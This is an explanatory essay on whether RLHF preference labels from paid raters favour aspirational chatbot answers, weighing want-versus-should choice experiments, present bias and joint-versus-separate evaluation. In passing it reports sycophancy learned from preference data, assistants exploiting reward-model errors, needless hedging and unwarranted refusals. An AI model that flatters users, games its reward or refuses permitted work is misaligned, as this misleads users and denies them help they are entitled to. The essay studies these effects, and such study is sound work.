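# Whether offline preference labels skew chat-assistant reward models toward aspirational responses

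## What are preference labels, and what would make them aspirational?

A preference label records a person's judgment that one chatbot answer is better than another. The companies that make chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect many of these labels and use them to train their models. Paid raters do much of the labeling. They read somebody else's question and mark the better of two answers, neither of which they need themselves.

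That detachment could affect which answers raters prefer. In choice experiments, people pick more of what they think they should have when they choose in advance or compare options side by side, and more of what they want when they choose for right now. If rating answers resembles choosing in advance, the labels would favour answers that are more improving, careful or demanding than the ones users would pick while working on a real task. Assistants trained on these labels might then favour such answers too.

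Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that turns preference labels into model behaviour. It is part of post-training, which developers do after a language model has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides today's post-training into three parts. Worked examples teach the model to answer questions, preference labels shape its style and other qualities that are hard to write rules for, and automatic checks reward correct results in fields such as mathematics. Preference labels therefore matter most for questions without a checkable answer.

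Developers still use preference labels, but no longer rely on them alone. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the post-training materials in its public summary of Gemini's training data. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, standard chat-based RLHF data made up the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4. Anthropic now also trains on documents that reflect the principles it wants Claude to follow, and on a wider range of simulated situations. In the system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced in part by ConductAtlas, Anthropic still describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection".

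### From a label to an assistant

Lambert uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to show how much answers can differ in format. One answer is a single sentence that recommends keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other is a plan with headings, a list of things to do tonight, a list of daily habits, a rule to remember, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

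Suppose a developer shows both to a rater, and the rater picks the programme. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. In many labelling interfaces, the rater also records how much better the chosen answer is, but developers commonly drop this rating before training and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected".

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version of this process that Lambert treats as canonical. At OpenAI, they hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to prompts that came mostly from the company's customers. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers for each prompt, which yielded six to 36 pairs. They had to infer from the prompt alone what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors could guess wrong. Two contractors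 agreed on the better answer about 73 percent of the time.

No team of raters can judge every answer that an assistant might give, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score. A statistical rule from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

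Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Used in reverse, the rule gives a best-fitting gap of about 1.1 points if three raters in four prefer the sleep programme to the single sentence. Training adjusts the reward model until the probabilities it implies match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

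This calculation uses nothing about the rater except which answer they chose. A rater who chose the programme because it looked thorough and a rater who chose it because she meant to follow it produce the same label. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert lists what goes into the single number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface.

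In the last step, the assistant answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because an assistant trained to raise its score can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Some other methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. These methods still depend on annotators' judgments, as Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, so the same question about the labels applies to them.

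Judgments can also come from people who do need the answer. ChatGPT has at times shown users two replies and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that users far outnumber the full-time annotators whom the major companies employ, but that nobody controls the quality of users' clicks. An offline label is a judgment made outside real use by someone who does not need the answer. An in-use choice is made by someone pursuing a purpose of their own, and it can be a pick, a rating or whatever they do with the answer.

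### Want options and should options

The vocabulary for the conflict between these two comes from research on self-control. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, reviewed that research and proposed a definition. Of two options, one is the want option and the other the should option if both of these conditions hold:

- The want option gives more utility (benefit or satisfaction) at once.
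- The should option gives more utility over all later periods added together, with an ordinary discount for delay.

Pizza is a want option compared with salad because it tastes better to most people tonight but does less for their health later. An action blockbuster is a want option compared with a history documentary. The labels depend on the pair, so the same documentary could be the want option when the alternative is a statistics textbook.

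Milkman and colleagues stress that a should option can be the worse choice, because the better choice is whichever option has the larger total value. If a want option is worth 10 units now and 2 later, and a should option 4 now and 6 later, both fit the definition, but the want option has the larger total, 12 to 10. People sometimes choose the should option when the want option would be better. In a 1993 experiment that Milkman and colleagues describe, Wilson and colleagues let students choose between an impressionist print and a humorous poster. Students who first had to think about why they liked or disliked each one chose the print more often and were later less satisfied with their choice. Milkman and colleagues nevertheless hold that the opposite error, such as eating too much pizza or saving too little, is more common and more harmful.

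So for chat assistants, an excess of should options among the preferred answers would show that raters and users choose differently, but it would not by itself prove that the labels are good or bad.

### Edifying, cautious and effortful answers

An answer is aspirational when it is the should option of a pair, and chatbot answers can be that in at least three ways.

An edifying answer teaches the user something. Suppose a student asks for help late at night with a homework equation. If the reply gives the finished solution, she can copy it and go to bed. If it gives only a hint about the next step, she has to work out the rest herself, but she will be better prepared for the exam. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly distinguish an assistant that acts as a concierge and does the task from one that acts as a coach and challenges the user.

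A cautious answer guards against later harm. Suppose a tenant asks whether she may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating. A direct reply would be yes or no, while a cautious one adds that the law varies by place, warns her about eviction and refers her to a tenants' advice service. The most cautious response is to refuse to answer. Caution is aspirational only if the later benefit is real. When Ouyang and colleagues asked their model what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, which made the answer worse without protecting anyone.

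An effortful answer takes more work to read or act on, and its benefit comes later. In the sleep example, the single sentence takes five seconds to read, while the programme takes a minute to read and some weeks of changed habits. Here too, the outward feature can occur without the benefit. If a reader is impressed by a long answer but skims and forgets it, they get the pleasure now and no benefit later, so for them the long answer may well be the want option.

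These qualities don't always occur together. A hint is usually shorter than a full solution, and a refusal is shorter than almost any other response. The sleep programme is effortful, but it is also slightly cautious because it ends by referring the user to a clinician. So evidence that raters like length is not evidence that they like caution or teaching.

It is hard to tell how often users face a real conflict of this sort. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces a test set of 250 scenarios, drawn from 100 domains such as health and finance, in which a user's immediate preference gets in the way of a long-term goal. A language model wrote out the details of the scenarios. They illustrate the conflict well enough, but they don't show how often it arises in ordinary conversations. Many of those conversations,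 such as a request to reformat a table, may involve no such conflict.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim that offline labels favour aspirational answers has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that raters prefer such answers more often than users do on some prompts, perhaps those about homework or legal worries. One careful experiment on one type of prompt could establish this. The strong form is that the difference is general and large enough to shape the assistants people end up using. Establishing that would require evidence that raters differ from users in the same direction across much of what people ask, and that the difference persists through reward modelling and every other stage of training.

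Anderson and colleagues suspect something close to the reverse. In their account, a person who answers "which response is better?" during a session rewards whatever feels supportive at that moment, such as agreement, validation and face-saving language. Regret, dependence on the assistant and progress toward a goal appear days or weeks later, after the labels have been collected. Training on such judgments produces sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Lambert also lists sycophancy and verbosity among the biases that preference data can pass on to a model.

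Their argument fits best where the rater is also the person in the conversation, because a rater who reads a stranger's prompt is not the target of the flattery and may be less moved by it. Anderson and colleagues also compare the labels with users' long-term well-being, whereas the aspirational claim is about how labels differ from what users choose when using the assistant. Labels could therefore favor flattery less than users' own clicks do, but still more than is good for users. A finding that raters pick the pleasing answer more often than users do would directly contradict the aspirational claim.

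Many labels may also express no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts annotators' responses into four types: genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, artifacts of the measuring instrument, and "non-attitudes", where the annotator has no preference and answers only because the task requires it.

### What counts as a tilt

For any pair of answers, the aspirational tilt is the share of offline raters who prefer the "should" option (the one people think they ought to prefer) minus the share of people who prefer it while using the assistant. A preference for long or careful answers among offline raters doesn't by itself show a tilt, because users may prefer them just as often.

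Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer the sleep programme to the single sentence. If 70 percent of people who are actually sleeping badly also prefer it, there is no tilt, however long the programme is. If only 50 percent of them do, the tilt is 20 percentage points. A reward model that fits the raters perfectly will then score the programme about 0.85 points higher than the single sentence, whereas one that fits the users' own choices would score the two equally. The tilt would also be 20 points if 40 percent of raters and 20 percent of users preferred the programme, even though most raters would have chosen the single sentence.

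Careless clicking can look like a tilt toward the "should" option, because random choices pull the share of raters who pick it toward 50 percent. If only 20 percent of users choose that option, raters who click at random would appear to tilt toward it by 30 points. If 80 percent of users choose it, the same raters would appear to tilt away from it. A tilt toward the "should" option in both cases is therefore harder to attribute to noise.

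Even if labels differ from users' preferences, the difference may have little to do with labellers' detachment from the answers they judge. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that their model hedged even on questions with a fairly clear answer, and they suspected this was because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. Such instructions could well produce labels that favour more cautious answers than users would pick. In Coyne's terms, the annotators are then an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Lambert treats it as an open question whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether preferences from a workplace carry over to users. A developer can remove a skew caused by the instructions by rewriting them, but a skew caused by labellers judging answers they don't need would remain.

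## What do experiments show about choosing what we should and what we want?

Most of the evidence that people choose differently when they choose ahead of time comes from experiments with money, films and food. Milkman and colleagues' 2008 review describes an early experiment in which Ainslie and Haendel asked one group to imagine choosing between $50 immediately and $100 in six months. Most took the $50. A second group chose between $50 in 12 months and $100 in 18 months, and most took the $100. Both groups were deciding whether an extra $50 was worth waiting six months for, so on the standard economic view they should have answered alike.

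Economists usually explain the difference by present bias, an extra discount people apply to any benefit that doesn't arrive immediately. The discount applies only to the $100 in the first choice, but to both sums in the second, so it doesn't change their ranking there. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, prefer the term "present-focused preferences" because "bias" implies that the impatient choice is a mistake. Someone who chooses ice cream over kale for today, but kale over ice cream for tomorrow, has present-focused preferences whether or not wanting the ice cream is a mistake.

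Besides present bias, Ericson and Laibson list several mechanisms that could produce that behaviour: temptation that people feel only when choosing for now, a conflict between a planning self and a short-sighted one, distorted perception of time, poor forecasts of the future, and distrust. A person who doubts that the experimenter will still be paying out in six months has a good reason to take the $50. Milkman and colleagues also mention this problem, along with one that works in the opposite direction. People enjoy what money buys rather than the money itself, so cash may tempt them less than a real treat would. For both reasons, experiments with goods that people consume are more informative.

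### Films for today and films for later

In the best-known experiment of that kind, Read et al. (1999, *Mixing virtue and vice*) let people rent three films on three different dates from a list of 14 highbrow and 10 lowbrow films. One group, chosen at random, picked all three films in advance, and the other picked each film on the day of the rental. People who chose on the day rented significantly more lowbrow films and fewer highbrow ones.

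Delay is one explanation, since those who chose in advance were mostly choosing for later. But they were also choosing three films together, and people who choose a set tend to vary their picks. A woman who prefers comedies every evening would rent three if she chose one film at a time, but might take two comedies and a documentary if she chose all three at once. Her wish for variety would raise her share of highbrow films from zero to a third, even if impatience played no part in her choices.

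Read et al. predicted that people who chose everything at once would make more virtuous choices, because of delay, and would mix the two kinds more, because of the taste for variety. Both predictions held for the films and in a second experiment, in which people chose between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw. The taste for variety can only explain a shift toward choosing the two kinds equally often. When people choose the virtuous kind less than half the time, both effects increase virtuous choices, so the difference between the groups does not measure either effect alone.

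Later reviewers tend to leave this complication out. Bitterly, Mislavsky and colleagues, in *Want-Should Conflict*, summarise the film experiment as a plain comparison between choosing for the same day and choosing for several days later. Other studies do support the general pattern. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, cite a 2007 laboratory study of films by Khan and several studies of food in which people also leaned toward immediate pleasures when choosing for the short run. Because these studies used new materials and designs, they are useful evidence that the pattern is not limited to one list of films, but they are a weaker check on the size of the original effect than an exact replication would be.

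### What customers did with their rentals and groceries

Milkman and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, in the records of Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. Customers on its most popular plan could keep three films at home for as long as they liked without late fees. Each customer kept an ordered list of films she wanted, and whenever she returned one, the company sent the next. Customers were choosing for the future when they added a film to the list, and for that evening when they picked one of the discs they had at home. A customer who wanted to have seen documentaries but never felt like watching one that evening would leave them unwatched.

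The researchers placed films on a scale from want to should using ratings from 145 American volunteers, who each scored 60 films separately on the two qualities. Five hundred of the rated films were in the Quickflix catalogue. The researchers used these to work out how features such as a film's genre and age predicted its score, then applied the formula to all 17,258 films in the catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning 1942 documentary about a campaign in Papua New Guinea, was at the should end of the scale, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film, was at the want end.

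The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. On average, customers kept a film for 12 days. The same customer kept a film about 2 percent longer if it was one standard deviation further toward the should end of the scale. The gap was modest even between films near opposite ends. The researchers estimated that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than the action film *Alien vs. Predator*.

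The researchers also looked for reversals, in which a customer returned two films in the opposite order from the one in which they received them. Among 11,964 pairs of consecutive rentals, customers reversed the order 13.3 percent of the time when the first film was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3 percent of the time when it was less of one. Adjusting for differences between customers and for the films' lengths reduced the gap to 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7.

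The effect is small. In roughly 87 of 100 pairs that began with the more improving film, customers returned the films in the order they had received them. When the researchers analysed each customer separately, the relation between a film's score and how long the customer kept it ran in the predicted direction for 55 percent of customers, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Milkman and colleagues argue that the reversal figures understate the true effect, because some customers had already watched or even returned the first film before the second arrived, so they could not change the order. That is plausible, but the holding times do not have this flaw and also show a small effect.

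The researchers found little sign that people held on to should films, such as documentaries, because they liked them more and wanted to watch them again or lend them to friends. Should films were somewhat less popular than want films, and when the researchers looked only at the 200 most popular titles, the effect on holding time grew by more than 30 percent.

Customers may have sensibly saved serious films for an evening when they would be in the mood for them, and this possibility is harder to rule out. The researchers reasoned that practice should not change a sensible habit, but people who were merely procrastinating might learn to stop. Customers who had rented more films did show a smaller gap. By the paper's estimates, customers of average experience kept a film about 2.1 percent longer for each standard deviation toward should, compared with about 1.3 percent for customers one standard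 deviation above average in experience. The corresponding change in reversals was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

The argument from learning isn't conclusive, since a customer who saves documentaries for the right evening could also learn to order them closer to that evening. The researchers therefore asked 121 people who had returned films out of order why they had done so. About 65 percent said the want film was more appealing when the time came to choose, and 31 percent said they were keeping the should film for the right mood. Only 4 percent said they had held on to the should film because they liked it so much more. These are recollections, and people may not know their reasons, but most gave one that amounts to procrastination.

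The same three researchers also studied a year of orders at a large North American online grocer. When customers ordered further ahead of delivery, should foods such as vegetables made up a larger share of the basket and want foods such as ice cream a smaller share. Customers also spent more when delivery was sooner. The study compared orders by the same customers, so differences between customers, such as health-conscious people planning further ahead, cannot explain the result. Differences between occasions might, since someone ordering for the same evening may be buying ice cream for guests rather than giving in to temptation.

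Companies' prices also fit the pattern, though less directly. Milkman and colleagues describe a study of about 300 American magazines by Oster and Scott Morton, who found that leisure magazines had higher newsstand prices, relative to their subscription prices, than investment magazines did, as one would expect if readers commit in advance to the magazines they think they should read and buy the others on impulse. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that gym members regularly paid for unlimited visits when paying per visit would have cost them less. They evidently expected to exercise more than they did, and may have misjudged how busy they would be as well as how willing they would be to go.

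### Seeing options together or one at a time

Offline labels usually come from people who see two or more answers together, while a user normally sees one. Psychologists call these joint and separate evaluation, and in some experiments people's preferences reverse between the two.

In 1992, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White first showed that people can prefer one option when they see two together and the other when they rate each separately. They asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over the revenue from a vacant lot and to judge possible settlements. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that 75 percent of participants found the $600 settlement more acceptable when they saw the two together, but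 71 percent rated the equal split higher when they rated the settlements one at a time.

Two years later, Bazerman and another group of colleagues found the same reversal with hypothetical job offers. One job paid the participant the same as other new recruits. The other paid the participant more than the first, but paid the other recruits even more. When participants compared the offers side by side, the great majority preferred the better-paid job. When they considered each offer alone, more of them said they would accept the job with equal pay.

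Bazerman and his co-authors explain these results by distinguishing what people want to do from what they think they should do. Being paid less than someone else causes immediate displeasure, while the extra money brings benefits later, so they treat the higher payment as the should option. They argue that people who see only one offer react to the insult of being paid less than someone else, whereas seeing both offers makes people weigh the pros and cons explicitly and so makes them more likely to choose the higher payment.

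The explanation depends on labelling the right option the "should" option, and it is not always obvious which option that is. In the neighbour dispute, it is the settlement that gives the participant more money, even though many people would say that one should prefer an equal split. In a 1993 study by Irwin and colleagues, which Milkman and colleagues also cite, the "should" options were public goods such as cleaner air, and the "want" options were personal goods such as a new video recorder. People were willing to pay more for the public goods in joint evaluation and more for the personal ones in separate evaluation. Later benefits can justify each classification. But if the "should" option can be either the more selfish or the more public-spirited one, it becomes easy to label whichever option wins the direct comparison the "should" option.

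Hsee's explanation does not depend on such classifications. Some qualities are harder than others to judge without a comparison. Hsee and colleagues demonstrated this by asking 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from a score on an unfamiliar exam. When the students knew nothing about the range of scores, they gave an applicant with 1,100 an average rating of 5.1 out of 10 and one with 1,400 an average of 5.8. When they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

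One option may be better on a quality that is easy to judge without a comparison, and the other on a quality that is hard to judge without one. People who see the options separately will then go by the easy quality. The hard quality gains weight among people who see the options together, because they can compare them on both qualities, and this may reverse the ranking.

In one of Hsee's experiments, participants said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both offered the experienced candidate more ($33,200 against $31,200), but among those who saw only one, the candidate with better grades received the higher offer ($32,700 against $26,800). Students know what a good grade is, but few could tell whether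 70 programs is a lot. Participants gave a salary in every condition, so the reversal cannot come from a change in the type of question. The reversal in the neighbour study might have come from such a change, because people chose between settlements in one condition and rated them on a scale in the other.

Hsee then tried to switch the reversal off. He asked students what they would pay for two CD players. One held five discs and had a distortion figure of 0.003 percent. The other held 20 discs and had a figure of 0.01 percent. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound, but only some of them learned that the figures for most players ran from 0.002 to 0.012 percent. These are the average prices that they offered:

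| What students knew | How they saw the players | Five discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No range for distortion | Together | $228 | $204 |
| No range for distortion | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Range for distortion | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Range for distortion | Separately | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the ranking reversed. With it, the students preferred the player with better sound whether or not they saw the alternative.

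Milkman and colleagues reply that some of Hsee's other results also fit the want-and-should account. In one, people who saw two music dictionaries together would pay more for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for an intact one with 10,000, but people who saw only one dictionary would pay more if it was the intact one. A torn cover is off-putting at first sight, so the intact dictionary could be the want option. The CD player result is harder to explain this way. One sentence about the usual range of distortion made the reversal disappear, and that sentence seems unlikely to have changed which player offered immediate pleasure and which offered lasting benefit.

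Hsee's account therefore has the better experimental support, at least for consumer products. It is still hard to tell which account explains the neighbour dispute, because $600 is difficult to judge alone and unequal treatment is also immediately annoying. For chatbot answers, Bazerman's account predicts that seeing two together should favour the one with more lasting benefit, while Hsee's predicts that it should favour whichever is better on the quality that is harder to judge alone. For example, a rater who sees a second answer may notice that the first left out three side effects of a drug, whether or not the user needed to know about them.

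### Distraction and frame of mind

People's choices also depend on how much attention they can spare. In *Heart and Mind in Conflict*, Shiv and Fedorikhin (1999) asked participants to remember either a seven-digit or a two-digit number while choosing between chocolate cake and fruit salad. According to Milkman and colleagues, 63 percent of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 42 percent of those remembering two.

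The theory behind the experiment is that the appeal of cake registers almost automatically, whereas thinking about its consequences takes mental effort. A person rehearsing seven digits has less capacity for those thoughts and goes by the first reaction. Shiv and Fedorikhin found the general pattern in two experiments, but both used the same pair of snacks, and they report that the results also depended on how the snacks were presented and how impulsive the participants were. The gap of 21 percentage points is around ten times the raw gap in reversals at Quickflix. The options may explain some of that difference, since the experimenters picked cake and fruit salad for their contrast, while the Quickflix customers were choosing between films already on their own lists.

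Whether people think in abstract or concrete terms also seems to affect their choices. Bitterly and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fujita and colleagues had some participants write about why they look after their health, and others about how they do it. The first group then showed a stronger preference for larger, later rewards. Psychologists who favour this explanation hold that people think about distant events more abstractly. For example, people might associate exercise next month with being healthy, but exercise this evening with practical details such as finding clean socks. On this view, other kinds of distance could have the same effect as distance in time.

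Thinking about a choice as part of a series can have the opposite effect. In three studies, Khan and Dhar let people choose a magazine, a film or a snack to enjoy right away. Some believed this was a single choice, and others believed it was the first of several similar ones. Milkman and colleagues report that those who expected more choices chose the virtuous option less often. Khan and Dhar argue that people excuse an indulgence now by expecting to do better next time. In the snack study, participants who believed they would be eating a virtuous snack the following week were less likely to choose one to eat right away.

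In the film experiment, Read's participants picked more highbrow films when they chose all three in advance. Khan and Dhar's participants made only the current choice, and the prospect of later choices made them more indulgent. So whether a broader view of one's choices favours should options depends on whether the person commits to the later choices or only expects to make them.

### Whose long-term goals?

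In nearly all these studies, the researchers or raters they recruited decided which option was virtuous. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) object to this practice in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*. They reviewed 291 experiments on self-control and food from 12 journals. In 96 percent, the researchers treated choosing the tastier food as a failure of self-control, choosing the healthier food as a success, or both. In about two-thirds, the researchers assumed, without giving evidence, that participants valued health over pleasure in the long run.

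Vosgerau and colleagues argue that a choice is a failure of self-control only if it goes against a long-term goal that the person ranks higher and she expects to regret it. By this definition, someone who isn't watching her weight and orders pizza hasn't failed, and neither has a vegetarian who orders pizza because the salad comes with chicken. A new vegetarian who gives in and eats the chicken salad has failed, although researchers would usually code her choice as virtuous.

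In one experiment, 413 participants read about a man who chose either chocolate cake or fruit salad for dessert. Most thought he would not see his choice as a failure of self-control, even when he chose the cake. A second experiment, with 805 participants, added information about the man's goals. When he was limiting his calories and expected to regret the cake, 82 percent thought he would see choosing it as a failure, compared with 9 percent when he had no such concern. When he had chronic heartburn and his doctor had told him to avoid acidic fruit, 62 percent thought he would see choosing the fruit salad as a failure, compared with 8 percent when he did not.

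The descriptions in the second experiment nearly give participants the answer, since they state whether the man will regret his choice. Vosgerau and colleagues acknowledge that readers may find the descriptions heavy-handed, but say that their argument is theoretical and does not depend on the results. The argument is a good one against treating every slice of cake as a failure of self-control. It does less to weaken the finding that choices shift with delay, because the groups in the film experiment chose differently whether or not anyone in them failed at self-control.

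The objection is relevant to how large the shift is and who shows it. In a study by Kivetz and Zheng that Vosgerau and colleagues discuss, a manipulation of self-control did not affect participants who did not think that eating cake instead of fruit salad harmed their long-term goals. If only people who feel a conflict respond, an average over everyone will understate how strongly those people respond. This may be one reason why the Quickflix effect was so small. Young American volunteers scored the films, and a film they saw as one people should watch, such as *Kokoda Frontline*, may have been one that an Australian customer with a passion for military history wanted to watch.

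Vosgerau and colleagues asked 40 students at a Korean university two questions to show how researchers could establish that a conflict exists. Thirty-six said that academic achievement was more important to them in general than watching films, and 37 said that they would enjoy a film that night more than studying. Thirty-three gave both answers, which the researchers read as a sign of preferences that change over time. But the first question is about importance and the second about enjoyment, so a student could always give both answers without her preferences changing. The wording of questions can therefore produce an apparent gap between should and want even when timing plays no part.

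Choosing in advance can also favour indulgence. Some people find it hard to spend money on themselves and later regret having missed out. Kivetz and Simonson found that such people would choose a luxury as a loyalty-programme reward over cash of equal or greater value. They chose the luxury to make sure they enjoyed themselves, because they would have spent the cash on necessities.

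## Is rating two chatbot answers like choosing in advance?

Rating two chatbot answers is only partly like choosing in advance. Neither someone who picks Thursday's film on Monday nor a rater who compares two answers to a stranger's question can enjoy the more tempting "want" option at the moment of choosing. But a customer who picks a documentary will have to sit through it on Thursday, whereas the rater will never have to act on the chosen answer by following the sleep programme, handing in the homework or withholding the rent. Labelling also has features that the film experiments lacked, such as written guidelines and an employer who checks the work. Some features of labelling may even push raters towards want options.

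### Nothing to gain from either answer

The best argument for the analogy comes from present bias. Economists measure it with beta, the factor by which people multiply the value of all later benefits when comparing them with immediate ones. A beta of 1 means no bias. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Xueting Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated a beta of 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards.

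Suppose the finished homework solution is worth 10 units to the student tonight and 2 at the exam, while the hint is worth 4 tonight and 9 at the exam. Without present bias, the hint is worth more in total, 13 to 12. With a beta of 0.75, which multiplies only the exam benefits, the solution is worth more, 11.5 to about 10.8. A rater who weighted the two benefits equally would show an aspirational tilt by picking the hint when the student herself, at midnight, would pick the solution.

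The size of the bias matters, because with a beta of 0.94 the student would pick the hint too. Much of the difference between a hint and a solution is effort, and Wang found that present bias is weaker for effort than for consumption, though stronger for effort than for money. The student may therefore be less tempted by the solution than people are by a cake or a comedy.

The argument also assumes that the rater weighs the benefits equally. He might instead try to picture what the student wants at midnight, as Ouyang's contractors had to infer what a customer wanted. If he does this well, his ratings will reflect her impatience and won't skew toward aspirational responses. Or he may have no view, since the answer doesn't affect him. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri et al.) describes an annotator who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in return,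 at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Raters and users also put in different kinds of effort. A rater who prefers the sleep programme doesn't have to change any habits, so a demanding plan may put her off less than it would even someone choosing in advance, who knows that the effort is coming. But she does have to read it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons collected by the chip company Nvidia. The average answer in it has about 1,700 characters, and the conversation leading up to it about 2,600. One comparison therefore takes roughly a thousand words of reading, whereas a user with a single answer can skim or stop. Because raters have to read the answers but not act on them, their ratings should favour answers that take effort to act on more than answers that are merely long. The film and grocery studies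 can't test this theoretical prediction, because their participants got what they chose.

### Choosing for a stranger

Experiments on choosing for other people have had mixed results. People often seem more patient when they choose for others between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are on the Family Tree*, found that people chose less impulsively for more distant relations. Li and Chu, in *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing*, found that social distance increased the preference for larger, later rewards, although other kinds of psychological distance did not all have the same effect.

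People seem to indulge others when choosing between goods for them. In six experiments on series of choices, Laran (2010), *Goal Management in Sequential Choices*, found that people choosing for themselves typically combined virtuous and indulgent items, whereas people choosing for family or friends focused on pleasure.

Lu, Liu and Fang (2016), in *Hedonic products for you, utilitarian products for me*, later tested the same idea on students. They asked 75 undergraduates to choose within 11 pairs, such as a documentary or a comedy and fruit or cake, either for themselves or for a named friend. On a nine-point scale, where 9 meant the strongest preference for the more pleasurable option, those choosing for a friend averaged 5.95 and those choosing for themselves 4.82. All 11 pairs showed a gap in this direction, but it was statistically significant for only four, which did not include the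 documentary and the comedy. A study of 70 other students found the same overall pattern, but it was absent for chocolate, perhaps the most tempting product on the list, and clear for headsets and laptops.

Lu and colleagues attribute the result to guilt, since their participants expected to feel less guilty about an indulgence they chose for a friend. They also note a limit to Laran's finding. He found more indulgence among supermarket shoppers who were choosing for others, but no difference in the first purchase of a laboratory study. The difference appeared in later purchases, when people compensated for earlier indulgences more if they were choosing for themselves than if they were choosing for others.

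If users behave this way, one might copy a solution on Monday and ask for a hint on Tuesday to make up for it. A rater who judges one answer for each of a hundred strangers has no reason to balance one choice against another, and might choose fewer hints than the users would, tilting the labels away from aspirational responses.

It is unclear which group of experiments is the better guide to rating. The fact that raters judge for strangers favours the experiments on delayed rewards, since people who buy cake for a friend probably hope to please the friend, whereas the user never learns that a rater existed. On the other hand, a chatbot answer is something to consume, like a film, and money tempts people less than treats do. Some of the apparent patience on behalf of strangers may also be carelessness, because random choices inflate the share of the less popular option, which is often the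 later sum. The present evidence gives no firm reason to expect that judging for somebody else tilts ratings in either direction.

### Two answers on one screen

Raters see the answers together, which on Bazerman's account favours options people think they should choose, and on Hsee's favours qualities that are hard to judge alone. An earlier Nvidia dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), offers a little evidence on how much the display matters. Annotators scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The difference between the two scores correlated with the stated preference at 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

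This seems to show that comparing the answers changes little, but the same people gave both judgments in the same session, with both answers in front of them. The pairs with equal helpfulness scores are more informative. In 45.5 percent of them, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer. The form did not allow ties, because the researchers wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. As a result, some labels depend on details that a user who saw only one answer might never notice. The detail could be a missing warning, which would favour the cautious answer, or a clumsy sentence, which would favour neither kind of answer.

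### Guidelines, reasons and supervisors

Written guidelines can push in either direction. The HelpSteer3 guidelines tell annotators to rank answers by overall helpfulness first, then by correctness and then by clarity. Several rules favour answers that are likely to be should options. Annotators are told to generally prefer responses that address a question's false premise or lack of a definite answer, and responses that add clarity through relevant extra explanation.

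Other rules discourage caution and length. Annotators tick one box when a response contains an unwarranted refusal and another when it contains irrelevant information. If two answers seem equally good, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. An annotator who followed these rules closely could well pick fewer long or evasive answers than one who followed her own taste. Ouyang's contractors had instructions to reward epistemic humility, which gave them a reason to favor cautious answers.

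The guidelines also determine which questions annotators rank answers to. For HelpSteer3, annotators had to set aside every request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, along with requests for unsafe content. They would not have ranked answers to the tenant who asks whether she may withhold her rent. The dataset therefore contains few labels, if any, on the questions where a cautious answer is most useful, and a reward model trained on it has to generalize to them from other questions.

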